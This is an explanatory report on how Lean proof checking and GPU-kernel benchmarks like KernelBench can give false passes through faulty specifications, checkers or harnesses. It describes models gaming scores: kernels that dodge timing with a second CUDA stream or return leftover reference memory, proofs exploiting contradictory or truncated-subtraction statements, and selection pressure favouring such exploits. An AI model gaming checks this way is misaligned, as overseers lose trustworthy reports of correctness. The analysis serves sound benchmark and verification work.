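# Where exact verification fails: the specification, the checker and the harness around it

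## What does an exact check certify, and what else must be trusted?

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language strict enough that a computer can check every step of a proof. In theory a person could check the steps by hand, as Hales (2026) points out in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but there are so many that the checking is left to software. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to check many results, including the four-color theorem and the Kepler conjecture. AI developers mostly use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura created.

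A GPU kernel is a program that runs one computation, such as the multiplication of two matrices, on a graphics processor. Training and running AI models consists largely of such computations, so a faster GPU kernel saves time and electricity. Engineers usually check a new one by running it next to a slower program that they trust, comparing the outputs and timing both. (The word "kernel" has an unrelated meaning in proof assistants, where the proof kernel is the small program that checks each finished proof.)

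AI models now write both, and a machine can check either without anyone reading the answer. That makes the two fields attractive for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models, and for reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. People disagree about how much such a check is worth. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who are learning Lean, describes two reactions. Some people concluded that the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others said the code proves little, because Lean had recently had a soundness bug (a fault that lets the proof kernel accept a proof of a false statement) and because AI models game whatever scores them. The post argues that Lean code is real evidence,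 but that if an AI wrote it, the reader has to run some tests before relying on it.

### From a Lean file to a benchmark score

Take the claim that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. Before any proving starts, a person or a language model has to write the claim in Lean:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b)
```

The brackets introduce two natural numbers and the assumptions that both are even, and the conclusion follows the last colon. Lean does not compare this line with the English sentence. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to score AI provers, and attributes most defects to the translation from English to Lean.

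The prover then adds a proof, usually written in tactics, which are short commands that each run a program to work out part of the argument. Here the tactics would unpack the assumptions into a = r + r and b = s + s, then show that a + b equals (r + s) + (r + s).

The next part of Lean is the front end, which turns source text into the core language used by the proof kernel. The Lean manual's chapter *Elaboration and Compilation* divides this work into stages. A parser turns the characters into syntax trees. Macro expansion rewrites shorthand into more basic syntax. Elaboration translates the result into the core language and fills in everything the source text leaves out, such as the fact that a plus sign means addition of natural numbers. For the theorem above, the front end produces two expressions, which Lean users call terms. One is the statement, and the other is the proof with every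 inference spelled out.

The proof kernel receives both the statement and the proof as terms. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by confirming that the proof term has the type that the statement term describes. *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery for building expressions in Lean's logic and checking them. It does not search for proofs, and Lean's reliability comes from this separation between finding proofs and checking them. If a bug in a tactic or incorrect language model output leads to a proof term with a bad step, the kernel rejects it. According to the Lean manual, bugs in tactics therefore do not threaten soundness.

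The statement has no such protection, because the front end also produces the statement term and the proof kernel has nothing to compare it with. Lean lets users define new notation and write their own elaborators, which mathematicians find convenient, but elaborating a command can run arbitrary code, including code that reads and writes files. In a file from an untrusted source, the line a reader sees can therefore differ from the term that reaches the proof kernel. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may try to trick the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious class.

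When the proof kernel accepts the theorem, Lean stores it in a compiled file. The ordinary ways of adding a theorem to that file all go through the kernel, but low-level code can bypass it and add a theorem the kernel never checked. The Lean project offers a separate tool, lean4checker, that replays the stored proofs to catch this.

An accepted proof also depends on its axioms, which Lean assumes without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three, according to the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual. One makes equivalent propositions equal, another picks an element out of any nonempty type, and the third governs quotients, which merge related elements into one. Users can declare further axioms, and Lean cannot check whether these are consistent. An example in the chapter declares a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line.

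The placeholder `sorry` works by the same mechanism. An author writes it where a proof is still missing, and Lean turns it into an axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves any statement. Lean prints a warning but no error. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, including those inherited from other theorems, so it reveals any use of `sorry`. It also reveals native evaluation, a shortcut in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. A proof that uses this shortcut relies on the entire compiler being correct.

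`#print axioms` does not list false assumptions inside the theorem itself. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2022), Yakov Pechersky posted a lemma that assumes 1 = 2 and concludes 3 = 4. Lean correctly accepts it and reports no axioms, since the lemma asserts only that 3 = 4 follows from 1 = 2. The lemma is vacuous, meaning that its assumptions are contradictory and so anything follows from them.

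The last component is a script that runs Lean on each submission and counts the accepted proofs. If Lean accepts 61 of 100, the script reports 61%. The script's author has to decide which Lean version to run, which axioms to permit and how to handle warnings. Lean gives only a warning for `sorry`, so a script that checks only for errors would count a file containing it as a solved problem.

The proof kernel is a program and can have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them, and describes four additional proof kernels that users can now run on the same proof. One of these, con-leche, comes with a machine-checked proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory, which means it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but a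 fault in the compiler or runtime software could still produce a wrong verdict. Breitner (2026), con-leche's creator, recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, the people who rushed to check it turned to con-leche.

The strictest procedure in the Lean manual uses comparator, the Lean project's tool for checking an untrusted proof against a trusted copy of the statement. Even then, the user must trust Lean's logic, the proof kernel, comparator's own code and the sandbox that isolates untrusted code, and must trust that the trusted statement contains no human error.

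### From a GPU kernel to a speedup

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the standard benchmark for GPU kernels. Each of its 250 tasks gives the model a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. One task, for example, multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix. The model has to return a faster program that gives the same output.

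Checking starts with five sets of random inputs. The harness runs the reference and the replacement on each set and compares the outputs number by number. It cannot demand identical numbers, because computers round after every operation and the rounding depends on the order of the operations. Each entry in the matrix product above is a sum of 131,072 terms, and two correct programs that add the terms in different orders will usually disagree in the last digits. The comparison therefore allows a tolerance. PyTorch's usual rule, as Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, gives it, accepts an output x against a reference value y when

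|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol · |y|

where atol is an absolute allowance and rtol a relative one. With both at 0.01 and a reference value of 2, the permitted gap is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, so 2.02 passes and 2.05 fails. With both at 0.0001 the gap shrinks to 0.0003, and 2.02 fails as well. Benchmark designers choose these constants, and their choices differ a good deal. *The FM Agent* (2025) gives KernelBench's original tolerance as 0.01 and tightens it to 0.0001, while Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, use 0.001 for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for a coarser 16-bit format.

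Then comes the timing. A graphics processor works through queues, which Nvidia's programming system CUDA calls streams. The main processor adds work to a stream and carries on without waiting for the result, so an ordinary clock on the main processor may stop long before the computation does. KernelBench places time marks, called CUDA events, in the stream before and after the work and takes the interval between them. Ouyang and colleagues do three warm-up runs, then time a hundred runs and take the mean. The speedup is a plain ratio:

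speedup = (mean time of the reference) / (mean time of the replacement)

If the reference program takes 2 milliseconds and the replacement takes 1, the speedup is 2. The reference program therefore both defines the correct answer and provides the baseline for speed.

The benchmark combines correctness and speed in a score called fast_p, the fraction of tasks on which the replacement passes the correctness test and has a speedup greater than p. If a model's replacements pass the correctness test on seven of ten tasks and run faster than the reference on four of those seven, its fast_1 is 0.4 and its fast_0, which is its correctness rate, is 0.7. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, keeps the five correctness trials and the hundred timed runs as defaults.

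Both procedures give a definite yes or no, but they support very different claims. One accepted proof establishes the theorem about even numbers for every one of infinitely many pairs, while five random tests check only five inputs. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they sample because no algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two always behave alike. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). Lean avoids this problem because the prover must supply the proof and the proof kernel only checks it. For the same reason, a statement may still be true when Lean rejects a proof of it.

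Ouyang and colleagues checked whether five test inputs are enough by running 100 generated GPU kernels on five inputs and on a hundred. Fifty kernels passed every test in both cases. Nineteen produced wrong values on every input, and the other 31 did not compile, crashed, or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others, so the extra 95 inputs caught no further errors. But all the inputs had the same shape and came from the same generator, so the experiment is good evidence about how many inputs are needed and hardly any about how varied they should be.

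### Three layers and a test for placing a fault

Errors can enter at three layers between an answer and its score. The specification defines what a correct answer must satisfy, either as a formal statement or as a written task with a reference program. The checker decides whether an answer meets the specification; in Lean this is the proof kernel, and for GPU kernels it is the correctness test. The harness is everything that carries the answer to the checker and turns the verdict into a score: Lean's front end, file access, timers, caches and the scoring script. A false pass is an answer that is scored as correct or fast but does not do what somebody wanted.

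A fault belongs to a layer if making that layer perfect, while leaving the other two unchanged, would remove the false pass. This replacement test is original to this report; Ammanamanchi and colleagues have published a taxonomy of Lean benchmark faults that uses different categories. A perfect specification describes exactly what its author wanted. A perfect checker accepts an answer only if the answer meets the specification as written, even if the specification is foolish. A perfect harness supplies the right input, measures the right time and reports the verdict unchanged.

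A proof checker can correctly accept a proof of the wrong statement. Suppose someone asks an AI prover whether a − b can never be negative when a and b are natural numbers. In ordinary arithmetic it can, since 2 − 3 = −1. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean has to return a natural number, and Lean's library sets 2 − 3 = 0. Written with this truncated subtraction, the claim is true for every a and b, and the prover gets full marks for a one-line proof. The fault lies in the specification, because the proof is valid and would pass even with a perfect proof kernel and a perfect harness. If the statement used integers instead, it would be false and no valid proof could exist. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) describes a larger example, constructed deliberately. Truncated subtraction in a statement that resembled Goldbach's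 conjecture let the primes 3 and 3 serve as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20, and all six proof kernels that checked the proof accepted it.

A checker can fail even when the specification is correct and the harness works. Suppose a task asks for a GPU kernel that adds up a list of any length. The submitted program adds numbers in blocks of four and ignores any left over, but the only test uses lists of length 8. The program correctly returns 8 for eight ones and passes, though it would also return 8 for ten ones. The specification already requires the program to handle every length, so a perfect checker would reject it. Sarkar planted a similar bug in a GPU kernel for softmax, which turns a row of numbers into proportions that sum to one. The bug appeared in none of ten tests at regular sizes such as 256, but in six of ten at awkward sizes such as 3.

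The block-of-four program would have been correct if the task had specified that every list has length 8. KernelBench does fix the input shape in the task, and Zhang and colleagues regard tailoring a GPU kernel to a known shape as legitimate optimization. If the person who wrote the task needed a program that handles all lengths but forgot to say so, the same program would reveal a fault in the specification.

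In the harness example, the fault is in the timer. The reference and the replacement both take 4 milliseconds, and the replacement computes the right answer. But the replacement runs its work in a second CUDA stream, while the time marks are in the first. The marks are therefore only 0.1 milliseconds apart, and the harness reports a speedup of 40. The specification is sound, and the checker was right to accept the output, but a perfect timer would give a speedup of 1. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), a study by an organisation that evaluates AI models, dropped 17 solutions that used CUDA streams because its timing could not measure them reliably.

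Some faults belong to two layers. Suppose the reference program adds 3 and 4, writes 7 into a block of memory, and releases the block. The submitted program does no arithmetic, but requests a block without clearing it, happens to get the same one, and returns the 7 still stored there. A perfect harness would have wiped or isolated the memory, so the program would have returned a wrong value and failed the test. A perfect checker would also have rejected the program, because one that never adds anything does not meet a specification for addition. Either repair removes the false pass, so the harness and the checker share the fault. METR removed one suspiciously fast result from its data that it believed had arisen this way. An answer may also exploit two separate faults, each sufficient for a pass, and then only repairing both layers removes the false pass.

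### Who was looking for the fault

Faults in a verifier can come to light through a directed bug search, in which a person tells a model to look for them, or through optimization pressure. Under optimization pressure, nobody asks for faults, but training or search favours whatever scores well. Reinforcement learning creates this pressure, and so does simply selecting from many attempts. Ouyang and colleagues let the model DeepSeek-V3 make a hundred attempts at each KernelBench task of middle difficulty and counted a task as solved if any attempt was correct and faster than the reference. The share of solved tasks rose from 4% with one attempt to 37% with a hundred. Such a procedure keeps a false pass as readily as a good solution.

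A successful directed search shows that the fault exists and that a model of that ability can find it when asked. Only records of training or scoring can show whether a model whose only job is to prove theorems would end up using the fault. So far, the evidence differs between GPU kernels and Lean. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the Stanford lab behind the benchmark, the Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports false passes from models whose task was to write fast code, including empty programs that reuse the reference's memory and work that runs outside the timed stream. Breitner, who works on Lean, reports a wave of faults in Lean's proof kernels during 2026 but writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without an explicit request.

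Breitner's observation deserves weight because he works where such cases would surface, but it only tells us that he hasn't seen any. Developers do not publish most of their training runs, a successful exploit looks like an ordinary solved problem until somebody inspects it, and a model that can score through a careless statement or a lax script gains little by attacking the proof kernel. Handmade demonstrations, such as Karazoupis's version of Goldbach or Sarkar's softmax, show that a particular false pass is possible but don't measure how often models produce one.

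## Where do faults turn up in formally verified software?

Formally verified software comes with a machine-checked proof that the code meets a specification. Programmers were producing it long before anyone trained a model to write proofs. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took about twenty person-years. Researchers have since searched several verified programs for bugs. The programmers who wrote them were not trying to fool a verifier, so the bugs show where honest mistakes can remain despite a proof.

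Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems that run on several servers and must keep their data consistent when a server crashes or the network loses a message. IronFleet's developers used the verification language Dafny, while Verdi and Chapar use the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the servers under a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random or altered input. Their fuzzer duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail. They also checked each system for bugs found in the other two or in similar unverified systems.

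"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs: two in specifications, three in verification tools and eleven in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. (One sentence of the paper mentions four tool bugs, but its table lists three.) None of the 16 was in the protocols, the intricate rules by which the servers agree on the order of events. The proofs covered this part, and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. In one year of bug reports from four unverified systems, they counted 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are large products with many users and the verified ones are research prototypes.

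Yang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in C compilers. Fonseca and colleagues cite this 2011 work as the only earlier study of a verified implementation. Yang's team generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the outputs. They reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including CompCert, which comes with a proof that its optimizations preserve the meaning of a program. Every other compiler had bugs in its optimizations, but the team found none in CompCert's after six years of processor time.

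CompCert failed in an early stage that nobody had verified. One test program checked whether −1 ≤ (1 && x). In C, (1 && x) is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert produced code that evaluated it as false. Yang and colleagues found five more such bugs in that stage, and CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of it.

### Specifications that left something out

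IronFleet's specification did not require the servers to carry out each request exactly once. Networks sometimes duplicate messages, and clients resend requests that seem lost, so a server that doesn't filter out duplicates might add 1 to a counter twice. IronFleet had such a filter, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider exactly-once execution part of the property they had set out to prove, but a user who relied on the word "verified" could still have received a server that counted twice.

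The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. One client uploads a photo and then posts a notice about it. A second client that sees the notice should also be able to see the photo. The test was supposed to confirm that the photo was not empty. Instead it checked the notice, inside a branch that runs only when the notice is present, so it could never fail.

A specification also includes a model of the machine that will run the program, and this model can be wrong. CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor omitted the size limit on a number inside one instruction. The field has 16 bits and can go no lower than −32,768, but CompCert generated an instruction with −44,432 in it, which the assembler rejected. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. The work uncovered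 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor on which the proof relied.

Specifications take a lot of work to write, and the largest recent project avoided writing any. Anthropic (2026) announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, short programs that pass arbitrary bytes to a library to see whether it crashes. Anthropic and its partner, the company Theorem, turned 239 of these tests into theorems.

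In the procedure Lim and colleagues describe, a compiler combines the library and one fuzz test into a single RISC-V program, with added checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash. A script generates the theorem that this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof, typically about 600,000 lines long, and Rocq's proof kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version.

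Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB to a single-threaded program. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) also mentions a fixed memory budget. The theorems therefore do not apply to a 65 MB input or to an application in which two threads call the library at once. They also do not apply directly to the copy of the library on an ordinary laptop, whose processor runs different machine code. Within these limits, the theorems cover inputs that random testing is unlikely to reach, such as the inputs of tens of megabytes needed to trigger some of the bugs the project found.

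The fuzz test limits what is proved even further, because it usually calls the library in one fixed way. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote themselves. Its read function should never copy more bytes than remain in the data, but it mistakenly compares each request with the total length. Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and an application reads 40 bytes twice. The second read starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end, into memory that belongs to something else. The fuzz test reads only once, and for a single read the total length is the right limit. The theorem is therefore true and the proof is valid, but any application that reads in two steps, as applications normally do, can trigger the bug. The example shows that such a gap can exist but not how many of the 123 libraries have one.

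Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, concludes that people should stop using the phrase "formally verified software" and instead name the properties they have verified. Keles argues that when verification took years, a researcher's reputation depended on proving something substantial, so readers could assume that the theorem was not trivial. They can no longer assume this now that AI produces such proofs in bulk.

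### The software beneath the proof

Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang. Verdi treated one read from the network as a client's whole request, and crashed when only part had arrived. It also erased its old backup before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between destroyed data. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat them, and a repeated old update could overwrite a newer value. These are specification faults under the replacement test, because the specification described a more reliable network and disk than the real ones, and the servers would have failed an accurate specification.

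One crash in Verdi happened in code that Coq had generated from the verified program. The function that lists the log entries a lagging server has missed calls itself once per entry, so it ran out of stack memory when a server was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof showed that the list would be correct but did not cover memory use.

A test from April 2026 shows that proofs by AI agents leave the same kinds of gap. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. Two functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but other proofs cover parts of the compression format. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, removed the theorems and documentation to hide from a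 Claude agent that the code was verified, then told the agent to look for vulnerabilities. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with a total of about 105 million executions.

The agent found no memory errors in the library's compiled Lean code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The first was in the code for opening ZIP archives. That code had no specification, and the agents had proved nothing about it. A ZIP file records the size of its contents, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded content size of several exabytes crashed the program.

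The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. It computes this sum in 64 bits, so a result that reaches 2⁶⁴ starts again from zero. With n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, the sum is 23. The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and lets the program read far more data into them, which overwrites neighbouring memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that point. It was not in the proof kernel, and it contradicted no theorem about lean-zip, because those theorems assume that the runtime works.

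Gopinathan's title annoyed some readers. In an online discussion, critics pointed out that nobody had used Lean to prove the faulty parts correct, and that the title led people to expect a bad proof or a bug in the proof kernel. One compared it to finding a bug in a file that no test covers, then announcing that the tests had proved the file free of bugs. Gopinathan's defenders answered that a user whose program crashes does not care which component is to blame. The critics are right about the proofs, since repairing both bugs would not change any lean-zip theorem. But Gopinathan was responding to an announcement by de Moura, Lean's creator. By Gopinathan's account, it presented the library as verified from end to end and free of implementation bugs, which the theorems did not support.

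### Tools that reported success by mistake

The most serious tool bug in the 2017 study was in the harness. IronFleet's build program, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each source file and searched the output for a summary line with the number of errors. Dafny relied on a prover called Z3 and counted only the errors that Z3 found. If Z3 crashed, Dafny therefore printed a summary with no errors, then a second message reporting the crash. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, so when Z3 crashed, it accepted any program, even one that asserted a falsehood, and built it without a warning.

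Fonseca and colleagues noticed this because IronFleet's copy of Z3 was packaged with incompatible libraries and crashed every time, which was one of the three tool bugs. In the remaining bug, which was similar to NuBuild's, Dafny reported that the files had passed if a user interrupted verification halfway. Developers fixed both faults with a few lines of code.

The core of the verifier had not accepted a bad argument in either case. This is weak evidence that such cores are safe, because the study excluded bugs in the verifier itself, and people have since found soundness bugs in the proof kernels of both Lean and Rocq. *Keel* (2026) directly compares a verified proof checker with an unverified one. Both check proofs about small programs that users load into Linux. In tests on about 64 million deliberately damaged proofs, the verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the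 same tests exposed five numbered bugs in the unverified one.

### From honest programmers to models rewarded for passing

These cases suggest where a model under optimization pressure might get a false pass, but the number of bugs in each place doesn't indicate how often that would happen there. Shim-layer bugs cause harm when the server is in use, after verification, so a model rewarded for passing verification has no incentive to add or remove them. Only four of the 16 bugs could let a wrong program pass verification: the two in specifications, NuBuild's misreading and the mishandled interruption.

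NuBuild's fault would have been the easiest to trigger by accident. Z3 can also crash by running out of memory, so a program that needed too much memory to verify could have passed. If someone had used these tools to reward a model, training could have reinforced writing such programs, even if the model had no information about why they scored well.

The gap in IronFleet's specification took little searching to exploit. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that repeatedly disabled random pieces of a chosen function and reran the verifier, until a version that no longer filtered duplicates passed. This took an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. The bug search was directed, since people had picked the functions and knew what the specification was missing. But the edits were random, and reinforcement learning can easily involve more attempts than these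 searches did.

Anthropic and Theorem anticipated a similar problem. Claude was allowed to repair the libraries, so it could have prevented a program from crashing by rewriting it to do nothing. According to Lim and colleagues, the developers penalized changes to the code, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and logged and audited every change. These precautions are not evidence that Claude tried to do this.

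It is harder to predict how often faults will turn up than where. Fonseca and colleagues explain the clean record of the verified protocols by a kind of redundancy: a wrong program gets through only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier happens to have a gap that hides it. This coincidence is rare when a programmer writes one program and means it to work, but it is more likely when a model makes thousands of attempts and learns from those that pass. Suppose that on a hard task the model writes a correct program once in 1,000 attempts, and a wrong program that fits a gap also once in 1,000. The verifier then rejects 998 of the 999 wrong programs, but half of the programs it accepts are still wrong. If the model cannot solve the task, every accepted program is wrong.

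## What happens when the formal statement is wrong?

Mathematicians can leave a gap in a specification as easily as programmers can. Xena gives the example of a short Lean file that defines a statement called Fermat's Last Theorem: if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The file compiles, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The definition doesn't require a, b and c to be positive, so the statement is false and nobody can prove it.

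A misformalization is a formal statement that does not mean the same as the informal problem. It can be stronger than the original, so that a prover has to show more than the problem asks, and perhaps something false. It can be weaker, so that a prover gets full credit for proving less than the problem asks. It can also be vacuous, with assumptions that contradict each other.

### Common defects

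A missing assumption makes a statement stronger. Ammanamanchi and colleagues give an example from CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. Given 997 points in a plane, with the midpoint of every pair coloured red, the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version did not require the 997 points to be distinct. If they all lie in the same place, there is only one red point, so the statement was false.

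Some missing assumptions are harmless. One exercise in ProofNet, a set of 371 problems from undergraduate textbooks, concerns a linear map on a finite-dimensional vector space, and the Lean version leaves out "finite-dimensional". Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this assumption essential, but the result holds in any dimension, because the axiom of choice, which Lean includes, guarantees that the subspace the exercise asks for exists. They also write that omissions typically make a problem easier. That is true when a conclusion is missing, but a theorem with fewer assumptions is at least as hard to prove, since any proof of it also proves the original.

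Translators also drop parts of problems. A 1983 problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove an inequality about the sides of a triangle and find when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, include only the inequality. A 1981 problem is to find f(4, 1981) for a given function f. The Lean version requires a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1), which is a step towards the answer.

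Truncated subtraction can turn a false claim into a true one, as in the earlier example of a − b, but it can also do the reverse. In one of the 5,560 problems in FormalMath, the set M contains a² + 1 for every positive integer a, so it begins 2, 5, 10. The set N contains b² − 4b + 5 for every positive integer b. With ordinary subtraction, the values b = 1 to 5 give 2, 1, 2, 5 and 10, and N contains everything in M, as the problem intends. In Lean's natural numbers 1 − 4 = 0, so b = 1 gives 0 + 5 = 5, and b = 2, 3 and 4 also give 5. The formal statement is false because N no longer contains 2, which is in M.

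Division by zero has a value in Lean, namely 0, because a Lean function must return something for every input of its type. The square root of a negative number and the logarithm of zero are also 0. These conventions can make a true statement harder to prove. *ProverBench* (Rute, 2025), a discussion thread on the Lean community's chat server, includes a miniF2F problem with the equation

2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x))) = 144/53

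from which the solver has to derive x = 3/4. On paper, nobody considers x = −3, −4 or −11/3, because each of them makes a denominator zero. In Lean the left side still has a value at these points (8/3 at −3, 3 at −4, and 2 at −11/3), so a proof has to rule them out. Deming Xu, who raised the example, could not get a DeepSeek model to prove it. Joseph Myers, who writes Lean versions of olympiad problems, described a convention that avoids the trouble: unless it is obvious, add an assumption that no denominator in the hypotheses is zero, and make the solver prove the same for the conclusion.

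### Contradictory assumptions: a worked example

Problem C6 on the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad is about an endless, repeating word made of the letters a and b. Its minimal period, N, is the length of its shortest repeating block. The minimal period of …ababab…, for example, is 2. A finite, nonempty word U is ubiquitous if the endless word contains all of Ua, Ub, aU and bU. The task is to prove that if N is greater than 2ⁿ, there are at least n ubiquitous words.

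An early version of CombiBench, which its developers have since corrected, expressed the assumptions like this:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `W : ℤ → Fin 2` | W is the endless word, with one of two letters at every integer position. |
| `n : ℕ+` | n is a positive integer. |
| `N : ℕ` | N is a natural number. |
| `hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N` | N is greater than 2ⁿ. |
| `hW : Function.Periodic W N` | Shifting the word by N places leaves it unchanged. |
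| `hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N'` | No natural number N′ below N is a period. |

The conclusion, which follows these lines, is that n different nonempty words are ubiquitous.

The mistake is in `hW'`. The natural numbers below N include 0, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it. So 0 is a period of every word under Lean's definition, and no word satisfies `hW'`.

A prover can use this to avoid the problem. Since n is at least 1, 2ⁿ is at least 2, so N is greater than 0. `hW'` then applies to 0 and implies that 0 is not a period. But 0 is a period, because W(z + 0) and W(z) are the same letter. Any conclusion follows from this contradiction, including the one about ubiquitous words. Changing the assumption to require 0 < N′ < N fixes the statement.

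Ammanamanchi and colleagues include a proof of this kind and label it model-generated, but they don't name the model or explain how the proof came about, so we can't tell from it how often models produce such proofs.

### What the 2026 audit counted

The audit by Ammanamanchi and colleagues covers miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench (325 problems, released by DeepSeek in 2025). The researchers ran automatic checkers over 13 variants of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and obtained 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, they report a machine-checked certificate of an error, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other.

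Most of the other findings are warnings. When the division checker reaches an expression a / b, it tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that b is not zero, and flags the expression if it fails. The assumption 0 < b is enough for the proof, but the checker can miss a condition built into a variable's type. The researchers labelled 55 warnings by hand and judged 42 of them real. Possible division by zero is the largest group, with 1,518 findings, and possible truncated subtraction accounts for 796.

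These totals are not error rates, because the variants overlap and a single statement can trigger several checkers. Seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F, and two of those contain the same statements in a different arrangement, so the totals count the same 74 findings twice.

ProverBench has 208 of the 398 certified findings, and most of these seem to be axioms that its developers declared where they needed ordinary assumptions. One problem is about a particular additive function T with T(1, 0) = 3, but the Lean file declares as an axiom that this equation holds for every additive function, including the one that is 0 everywhere. In Rute's thread, Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from this axiom in one line, and any prover that cites it can do the same.

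Automatic checkers of this kind cannot detect that half a problem is missing, since they never compare the Lean statement with the English. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried using language models to make this comparison on 92 problems, asking about six types of error in each. GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real, so a person still has to check them.

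Their taxonomy has three categories, which differ in who has to fix the fault. Fidelity issues arise when someone translates a problem into Lean, and careful review of the statement can fix them. Evaluation loopholes let a harness accept something that does not demonstrate the intended ability, and fixing them requires a stricter harness. Maintenance issues build up as Lean changes and people copy and edit the benchmarks. This category also includes problems that are wrong in the original English. One ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solutions of an equation, so even a perfect translation would be false. In the three-layer scheme used here, such a problem has a faulty specification, just like one with a bad translation.

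### Why bad statements can lower a score

A false statement can't be proved but still counts toward a benchmark's total, which lowers provers' scores. To test this effect, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults from four datasets, corrected them by hand, and gave both versions to two provers. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were all unprovable. After the correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. The test used only 20 problems and two small models, so it shows the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

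Weak and contradictory statements raise scores. Provers had lower pass rates on ProofNet#, a version of ProofNet in which people had repaired weakened statements, than on the original.

False statements lower a prover's score and contradictory assumptions raise it, so the two effects can cancel out. Suppose that 10 of 100 problems are false, another 10 have contradictory assumptions, and every prover spots the contradictions. A prover that solves half of the 80 sound problems scores 40 + 10 = 50%, the same as its success rate on sound problems. One that solves 90% of them scores 72 + 10 = 82%, and one that solves 10% scores 8 + 10 = 18%. The faults therefore shrink the gap between the strongest and weakest provers from 80 points to 64.

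### DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and a fourth root

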